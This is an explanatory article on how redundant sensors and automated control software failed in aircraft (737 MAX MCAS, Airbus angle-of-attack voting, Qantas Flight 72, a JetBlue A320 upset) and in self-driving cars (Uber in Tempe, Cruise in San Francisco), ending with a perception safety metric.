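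This happened more than two dozen times in six and a half minutes. The captain usually trimmed long enough to undo each command, and the stabiliser stayed near 5 units on its scale, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. Then he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections mostly lasted only one or two seconds. In the last minute the setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (about 42 kg) of force, but the elevators, the hinged surfaces that the column moves, could no longer overcome the stabiliser. The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

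Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser motor. Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) credits much of the recovery to a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The crew reported some of the warnings after landing, but not the shaking column or their use of the cut-out switches, so the mechanics did not look for a faulty vane.

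The FAA concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. One success with an extra pilot was weak evidence for this. The agency ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual but left the software unchanged for the time being. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after a false angle-of-attack reading, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

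### The hazard rating behind the single vane

Before a new aircraft can carry passengers, engineers rate each possible failure by its effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the European scale. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or injures people, and should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" failure may seriously injure or kill a small proportion of those on board, and should occur less than once in 10 million hours. A "catastrophic" failure can destroy the aircraft, and should occur less than once in a billion hours. American guidance follows the same principle and adds that no single failure should have a catastrophic effect.

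Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as major on the assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. In that time, MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.8 degrees. Boeing did not study repeated false activations, although a vane with a constant error causes them. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found Boeing's assumptions incorrect and inconsistent with a rating of major.

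Boeing's rating of the failure made the single vane look acceptable. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design in which one bad vane could cause it. Boeing in effect relied on the pilots as the second check on the vane, but gave them no information about what they were supposed to check.

Boeing intended a cockpit alert for disagreeing vanes to be standard equipment on the 737 MAX. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, and it did not work on Lion Air's aircraft. The revised alert works on every 737 MAX and appears when the vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

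### Two vanes: detecting an error without locating it

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required the redesigned flight control software. The software compares readings from the two vanes once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and a related function that adjusts the stabiliser as speed changes both switch off for the rest of the flight. The 21-degree error on Flight 610 would have triggered this shutoff.

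Boeing chose a limit of 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' mechanical tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower limit would switch MCAS off during ordinary manoeuvres, and a higher one would let larger errors through. With only two readings, the software cannot determine which is wrong. Switching MCAS off is reasonable because a pilot can fly the aircraft without it, but a function essential to flight would need a third source.

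If the vanes agree within the limit, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 2 degrees, the right vane steadily reads 2, and the left vane swings between −1 and 5. The middle value is always 2, so the swings have no effect.

When the unit that processes a vane's signal detects a broken wire or a short circuit, it marks the data as invalid, and MCAS uses the other vane alone. A bent or miscalibrated vane passes the electrical test, so the unit sends its wrong value marked as valid, as happened on Flight 610. The FAA accepted single-vane operation after a detected failure because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable.

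Boeing also limited the damage that a wrong reading can do. MCAS now activates only once per high-angle event and cannot start again until the measured angle has dropped well below the threshold. Its total command is also limited, and according to Boeing's *737 Updates*, a pilot can always counteract it with the control column alone. These limits matter because the comparison cannot detect an error that both vanes share. If both read 15 degrees too high, they would agree, and MCAS would push the nose down once, by no more than 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

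### Three vanes: Perpignan and Bilbao

With three vanes, the computer can vote, commonly by taking the median (the middle value) and rejecting any reading that stays too far from it. If the readings are 3.0, 3.4 and 24 degrees, the median is 3.4 and the computer rejects the third vane. But if two vanes are wrong and agree, the median is wrong too, and the computer rejects the only correct vane. This happened on two Airbus A320-family aircraft, with opposite results.

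On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a test flight before a German airline was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering its angle-of-attack vanes. According to FlightGlobal, water entered at least two of the three sensors and froze at cruising altitude. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reports that vanes 1 and 2 stuck in level flight at 32,000 feet and stayed stuck until the end of the flight.

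The angle of attack in cruise is small, so both vanes froze at a low reading. Later, at low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate the automatic stall protection. The real angle rose, but the frozen vanes still showed the cruise value, so the computer did not activate the protection. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

The crew did not know about the ice. The French investigators also criticised the crew for improvising the test and ignoring the minimum speeds in the test programme. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew lacked training and experience in such flights. The crew were waiting for the protection to activate, so a hidden failure of it was especially dangerous.

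The second case was a Lufthansa A321 that left Bilbao for Munich in the rain on 5 November 2014, with 109 passengers. Eight minutes after departure, vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later vane 2 stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. With those readings only 0.4 degrees apart, the computer discarded the third vane, the only one still working, according to Pen Test Partners' *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue*.

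An angle of 4.2 or 4.6 degrees is harmless in a slow climb, but a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies closer to the speed of sound. The threshold for the protection therefore falls as the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, rises. As the A321 climbed and its Mach number increased, the threshold dropped below the frozen readings and the computer lowered the nose. In a dive the aircraft gains speed, which lowers the threshold further. The real angle of attack was falling, but the stuck vanes did not register the change, so the computer received no signal to stop. In the worst case, pulling the sidestick all the way back cannot stop such a dive.

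The A321 was just below 31,000 feet when it began to dive. It lost 4,000 feet, according to BFU (2015), a summary of the German investigators' interim report. The crew stopped the descent but had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that Lufthansa's maintenance staff, after studying the aircraft's data from the ground, first suggested switching off air data unit 3. This had no effect, probably because the computer had already stopped using that unit's data. Twelve minutes later, the staff had worked out that vanes 1 and 2 were frozen. The crew switched unit 3 back on and unit 2 off, and the flight controls immediately changed to "alternate law", a simpler mode with fewer automatic protections. The aircraft then flew normally to Munich.

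Other measurements can reveal a wrong angle-of-attack reading when a vote among the sensors cannot. In steady flight with level wings, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch minus the angle of the flight path. An aircraft holding altitude with its nose 2.5 degrees up therefore has an angle of attack of about 2.5 degrees, whatever the vanes read. Gyroscopes and accelerometers supply the pitch and flight-path angle, and ice on a vane does not affect them. Software can also check for a vane that stays still while speed and pitch change. Both checks must allow for turns, gusts and vertical winds.

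Regulators concentrated on the hardware. Two years before the Bilbao flight, all the vanes on an Airbus A330 had become blocked during one climb. EASA (2012), the European regulator, suspected the conic plates fitted to the sensors. After Bilbao, EASA's *Navigation* (2015) replaced three earlier directives with a new one on changing the A320 family's sensors.

### How shared causes defeat redundancy

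How much redundancy helps depends on whether the vanes fail independently. Suppose each vane fails on one flight in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), an illustrative figure that does not come from any manufacturer. Three vanes form three pairs, and if failures are independent, both vanes in a given pair fail with probability p². The chance that at least two vanes fail on the same flight is therefore about 3p², or 3 in 100 million.

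Now suppose that a fraction β of each vane's failures comes from a cause that disables all three, such as ice or a shared design fault. The chance of losing the majority becomes approximately:

βp + 3(1 − β)²p²

With β at 5 percent, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is 2.7 in 100 million, so the total is about 170 times the independent rate.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that at least two of three vanes fail | Compared with independent failures |
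|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.1% | 13 in 100 million | 4 times |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 34 times |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 170 times |
| 10% | 10 in a million | 330 times |

Even if only 3 failures in 10,000 had a shared cause, they would account for half of the risk. Adding identical vanes hardly helps. With five, three would have to fail before the majority was wrong. The chance of three independent failures is about 1 in 100 billion, but the chance of a failure from a shared cause would still be 5 in a million. To reduce it, engineers have to remove the shared cause or make the sensors less alike by using different designs or physical principles.

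This model makes two simplifications with opposite effects. A shared cause may disable only one or two vanes, which makes the model too pessimistic. However, two wrong vanes outvote a correct one only if they agree with each other. Vanes that break for unrelated reasons will usually give different values, so the median may still be correct, while vanes that freeze within a minute of each other in the same airflow will usually agree. Shared causes therefore account for a larger proportion of the failures that make a vote give the wrong result than of failures in general.

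When Airbus developed the A330 and its sister model, the A340, it used failure analyses from its equipment suppliers to calculate the probability of two units giving wrong angle-of-attack data at once. The result was less than one in a billion flight hours. The two models had flown about 28 million hours by the end of 2009. If the estimate had been right, an A330 with all its vanes blocked would have been very unlikely so early in the fleet's life. A shared cause that the calculation did not include is a much more likely explanation.

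### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

During an A340 test flight in December 1991, long before the Perpignan crash, vanes 2 and 3 gave wrong readings for a time and outvoted vane 1, so the computer rejected the one vane that was right. Vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage and vane 1 is on the left, so air flowing past the aircraft at a sideways angle can affect vanes 2 and 3 alike. Airbus redesigned the software to deal with this, but the new version contained a gap that nobody noticed until 2008.

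On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Its angle-of-attack vanes worked normally throughout. Each vane sends its signal to its own air data inertial reference unit, a computer that also calculates speed, altitude and the aircraft's orientation. At 04:40:26 UTC, unit 1 began sending brief, wildly wrong values, called spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the unit had probably been labelling the value of one quantity as another and marking the result as valid.

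The flight control computers check the three units' angles of attack 25 times a second. Airbus's redesigned software worked as follows:

- **Normal operation.** The computer averages readings 1 and 2, one from each side of the fuselage, and limits how fast the result can change.
- **Rejection.** If any of the three readings stays too far from the median for more than one second, the computer ignores that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
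- **Holding.** As soon as reading 1 or 2 is too far from the median, the computer stops using the current readings and holds the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- **Return.** When the 1.2 seconds are up, the computer takes the average of the current readings 1 and 2 once, without limiting the change or comparing the readings with the median. It then goes back to normal operation.

Together, the two time limits handle most faults. If a reading jumps and stays wrong, the computer rejects it after one second, before the hold ends, and uses unit 3 instead. A single short spike is over by the time the hold ends, and further spikes during the hold have no effect. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because it considered this the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old value while manoeuvring. For the same reason, the software had to take a fresh value before it could start another hold.

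The safeguard fails when one short spike starts a hold and another is present when the hold ends. Neither spike lasts a full second, so the computer does not reject the unit. The table follows Airbus's simulated reconstruction of the first dive.

| Time since the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value the computer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average |
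| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, still held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on the rate of change, which normally slows the effect of an error, slowed the return to the correct value. The false angle set off two protections at once. One, which guards against a stall, moved the elevators by 4 degrees. The other, which counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain's sidestick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

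A larger spike would have done less harm. If the average of the spike and reading 2 had exceeded 30 degrees, the software would have switched to alternate law, which turns off the stall protection. With reading 2 at 2.3 degrees, this would have required a spike above 57.7 degrees.

### Injuries and the second dive

The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon at 04:42:27. The aircraft lost only 690 of its 37,000 feet of altitude in 23 seconds, but the sudden downward acceleration threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been seated with their belts unfastened.

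In a second, weaker dive less than three minutes later, the aircraft lost 400 feet. Meanwhile, the false data set off both stall and overspeed warnings, though the aircraft cannot fly too slowly and too fast at once. Fault messages kept scrolling past, but the message that would have helped most, which reported a fault in unit 1's air data, did not appear in time. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

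Each of the three primary flight computers has two channels, one that issues commands and one that repeats the calculation to check them. Separate teams had programmed the channels so that a programming error in one would not appear in the other. But both teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the gap. The channels detected only a slight difference in the timing of their answers, because they sample data at different moments. This led the first computer to hand over the elevators to another, which used the same algorithm. The handover did help after the second dive, when the accumulated faults put the aircraft into alternate law and the stall protection could no longer respond to the spikes.

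### How Airbus missed the gap and what it changed

Airbus's safety assessment of the flight controls ran to over 2,000 pages. It covered the possibility that a false angle of attack would cause a dive the crew could not counteract, and rated this as hazardous. But the only cause it identified for such a dive was wrong data from two units at once. Airbus had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the software could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had never seen more than a few per flight. The unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure.

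The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the gap by examining how the software responded to every type of input in each mode, and especially during changes between modes. That would be a huge task for an entire flight control system, but a reasonable one for a small change to a critical function. Simple checks, such as a limit on plausible values or a comparison with pitch, would also have prevented the accident or made it less severe. An airliner cruising steadily cannot have an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. The ATSB notes that each added check takes computing capacity and can introduce errors, so designers add one only when they see a need.

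The accident was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours. The ATSB calculates a rate of 3.6 per 100 million hours, which is within the limit for hazardous failures. A rate based on one event is uncertain, and the true rate could be five times higher, which would exceed the limit. Airbus's own target for this failure was stricter, at one per billion hours. If the software had met that target, the chance of one or more such events in 28 million hours would have been less than 3 percent.

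The same unit had sent spikes on an earlier flight, in September 2006. The crew received false stall warnings for half an hour, but no two spikes had the timing needed to cause a dive. Because the flight path did not change, nobody recognised the danger.

Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of this fault. It then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added further checks on whether the three readings agree. Qantas had the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. According to ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), wrong data from any one unit does not affect the redesigned algorithm. That finding does not cover two units being wrong together, as happened on the Perpignan and Bilbao flights.

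### A fault in the flight computer: the A320 in October 2025

On Flight 72, the error arose between the vane and the flight computer. Data can also become corrupted inside the flight computer, after all sensor checks are complete. One possible cause is a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip and changing a stored value. The ATSB could neither confirm nor rule out such a strike as the cause of the Qantas spikes, but it called these strikes a continuing risk for aircraft electronics.

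On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. The air was smooth and the weather clear, according to Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces text from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. According to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, it occurred during a probable switchover between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

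AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* summarizes the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, which lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four cabin crew and a height loss of about 100 feet. These injuries occurred even though the aircraft lost far less height than Flight 72.

Voting among the vanes cannot prevent this kind of fault, because the computer can send the wrong command to the elevators even when every vane is correct. Protection requires either memory that detects and corrects altered values or a second computer that compares the commands before the elevators move. Switching to another computer helps only if that computer starts from uncorrupted data.

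Airbus identified the ELAC as a possible factor, and regulators decided that other aircraft could be affected, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines to replace ELAC version L104 with L103+, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. EASA's directive also prohibited airlines from reinstalling an affected computer after replacing it.

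## Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023: self-driving cars that misread a pedestrian

On the 737 MAX and on Qantas Flight 72, a flight computer used a wrong value for one measurement. A self-driving car has more to judge, including what the objects around it are, where each one is going and, after a collision, what it has hit. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, tracked a woman for 5.6 seconds as she crossed the road, never classified her as a pedestrian, and hit and killed her. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Investigators found no failed sensor in either car.

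### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had equipped a Volvo XC90 with a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the SUV was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a lit road, with a safety driver at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, about 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. The table is based on the second-by-second record in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

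| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, outside the SUV's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
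| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
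| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Driver takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It used the label to assign the object a goal. For example, it normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal, assumed that it would stay where it was, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.

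Whenever the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most of the changes the software predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, it predicted instead that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction had her walking into the right lane. She was crossing at roughly 1.7 m/s, based on the lane widths and times in the investigators' record, so two positions a second apart would have been enough to project her path in front of the SUV.

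Keeping Herzberg's earlier positions might not have been enough for the software to predict her path. At 3.9 seconds, it had classified her as a vehicle for long enough to have some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles. The software had no goal for crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

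Uber had reason to expect people to cross in the middle of a block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers said they routinely met such pedestrians, and the drivers' training covered them. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will misclassify objects, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have expected.

The changing labels were evidence that the classification was unreliable, but the SUV held its speed until it began to slow for a planned right turn. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 107 m ahead. Braking at less than 2 m/s², about as hard as a driver brakes for a red light, would have stopped the SUV before it reached her.

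### A one-second delay before braking

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software classified the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the safety driver took over. Uber added this delay because the software produced false alarms, which could have made the car brake hard for no reason.

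After the one-second period, the software braked to its limit only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

These rules worked badly together. The delay began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A second later, the car was even closer. Unless the hazard had moved away or turned out to be false, braking still could not prevent a collision, so the software would not brake hard.

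When the software detected the emergency, the SUV was about 22 m from Herzberg and already slowing a little for its turn. The table shows the estimated effect of the delay, comparing what happened to what would have happened if the SUV had braked immediately from that point, assuming that the brakes respond instantly. Police measured the braking capacity of 0.92 g on the same road.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
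|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 31 mph |
| The same maximum, with the faster build-up that Uber adopted later | 22 mph |
| Full braking at 0.92 g | Stops just short of her |

Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly, because under Uber's limits the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum. The limits kept the ride comfortable, but they also applied in emergencies.

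### The safety driver and the disabled factory brakes

Uber's design made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency, but the software gave her no warning when it began to suppress braking. The only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Video shows her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

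The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It also criticised Uber for relying on one person for a task that people do badly. Research in aviation, shipping and industry has found that the less often an automatic system fails, the less carefully people monitor it, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried a second employee, but Uber removed that role so it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, and although managers seldom watched the recordings, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

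The XC90 also came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Volvo's own system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The SUV missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the SUV's speed. But a physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports the result. At the SUV's speed in the crash, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy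 pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's system would have begun braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency, so most of the difference in outcome came from how the two systems responded. Volvo's system would have braked hard immediately, which would usually have given Herzberg enough time to walk out of the car's path.

### San Francisco: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

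Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of its 2023 crash. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's report, with parts blacked out, and a law firm's review of how the company had dealt with regulators.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman crossing on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and then paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

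The robotaxi had tracked the Nissan and the woman accurately up to that point, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked each path only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route and did not consider what would follow if the two collided with each other. As the woman tumbled, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected that something was occupying the space ahead, but the command came a quarter of a second before impact and reduced the speed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

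Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the pedestrian even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane 6.5 m from the point of contact, would have prevented any contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a system that treated that collision as a hazard would have had about two seconds to start braking, which is a long time for a computer.

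The safety engineer Philip Koopman makes a similar case in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He also points out that the robotaxi accelerated by 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds the woman was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for someone in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have had more time to respond to what happened next.

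After the impact, the software inferred which side of the car had been involved from the last tracked position of a nearby object. The woman was so close that the robotaxi's body hid most of her from its lidar, leaving only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, in view. The tracked position was therefore beside the car, and the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact.

Cruise's software got the pedestrian's location wrong. The unstable label was not the cause this time, because after a collision the software responded to anything smaller than a motor vehicle, even an unidentified object, as if it were a person.

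### Why pulling over made the injuries worse

The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision. It rated a side impact as less severe and responded by pulling over to stop in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that the car still had to move.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
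|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins against the resistance of her body and traction control activates |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the left rear wheel's rotation and the others puts the car into a fault mode, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

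The robotaxi dragged her for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). The wide-angle camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. The wheel sensors registered that something was resisting the car's movement, but the software treated this only as a sign of a malfunction. The car stopped because of this supposed fault. Without that fault mode, Koopman notes, the dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

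Each of these signals could have had a harmless cause on its own. A wheel can spin on a wet road, and a camera can pick up a bystander's legs. But a pedestrian had just been hit a few feet away and had then disappeared from tracking. Together, this evidence left little doubt that the pedestrian was under the car, but no part of the software combined it.

After a problem, a self-driving car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The engineering guideline that defines the term does not claim that such a stop guarantees safety. Cruise designed the pullover to get a car out of moving traffic, which is sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle, since a car that stays put might be hit from behind. But if a person is under the car, pulling over causes severe injury, and staying put is far safer.

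The decision to pull over after a collision depends on the same weighing of harms as the decision to brake. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a minute while someone checks. The car should then pull over only if the chance that a person is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. When the car has just lost track of an injured pedestrian directly in front of it, its data cannot support an estimate that low.

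Cruise had contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona who could check what had happened. They connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should not have been able to move again without a contractor's approval.

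### When to wait and when to act

Uber's software held back its response until it had verified the hazard, while Cruise's acted at once on a wrong classification. The more useful difference, though, is how much risk a delay carried. At 43 mph, Uber's one-second wait used up about 19 m of the 22 m that remained. Cruise's car had stopped, so waiting would have added little risk, yet it moved off after a twentieth of a second.

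In both cases the software kept the car moving, or set it moving again, when its picture of the surroundings was poor. Slowing down or staying still would have been safer, and neither car needed to identify the pedestrian correctly to do so. But a car that slows or stops whenever it is unsure can be hit from behind or block traffic. Of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, 25 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These did not necessarily all follow unnecessary braking, but frequent false alarms would add to them. Cruise's cars had also caused friction with San Francisco by getting in the way of emergency crews and blocking traffic. Designers can ease this trade-off between false alarms and misses by making the first response mild, since lifting off the accelerator for an unclear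 object is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

Both systems also lost information they had already gathered. Uber's software deleted Herzberg's previous path each time it relabelled her, and Cruise's stopped reliably tracking a woman who could not have gone far. Koopman describes this as consistent with "forgetting" a pedestrian. A tracker can instead keep estimating a lost object's position with growing uncertainty, much as a Kalman filter does when readings are missing. The area where the person might be then expands until a sensor rules parts of it out. The space under the car would stay included because no sensor could show that it was empty.

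### Software changes and the end of both programmes

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. In May 2018 it pulled its self-driving cars out of Arizona, at a cost of about 300 jobs, as KQED reported. Testing resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. By then, Uber had made these changes:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
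- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer held back the brakes in an emergency, and it braked hard even if that would only reduce the speed of an impact.
- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority.

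When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, the car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash. But Uber's engineers had studied this case closely, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the delay. That is encouraging, but it applies only to speeds of up to 25 mph, where a car can wait longer for better data because it needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph. Uber sold the self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal announced in December 2020.

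Cruise's handling of the crash hurt the company as much as the crash itself. On 3 October, the day after the crash, company representatives met regulators and played, or tried to play, a video that showed the pedestrian being dragged, but they didn't point out the dragging. Poor internet connections probably kept some of the officials from seeing it properly. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew what had happened. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, this was partly because the department thought the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

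In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change the collision-detection software, so that a car would remain stopped after a crash of this kind. The company replaced many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 percent. By January 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM was by then sharply reducing its spending on Cruise (Fortune, 2024), and it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

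### Measuring which perception errors are dangerous

Developers usually compare object detectors by mean average precision, a score that reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. It gives a missed parked car in the distance the same weight as a missed cyclist directly ahead. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, cite the Tempe crash as a reason to measure perception differently. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and takes three things into account:

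- **Quality.** The starting point is how completely and precisely the system detects and tracks objects, with stricter demands on objects close to the car. The tracking part deducts points when the tracker confuses one object with another.
- **Relevance.** The method projects the movement of the car and all objects over slightly more than the car's braking time. If the system has missed an object that comes too close in that period, the method multiplies the score by a factor for the likely harm: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.
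- **Time.** Late detection lowers the score, which falls to zero if the delay exceeds the braking time.

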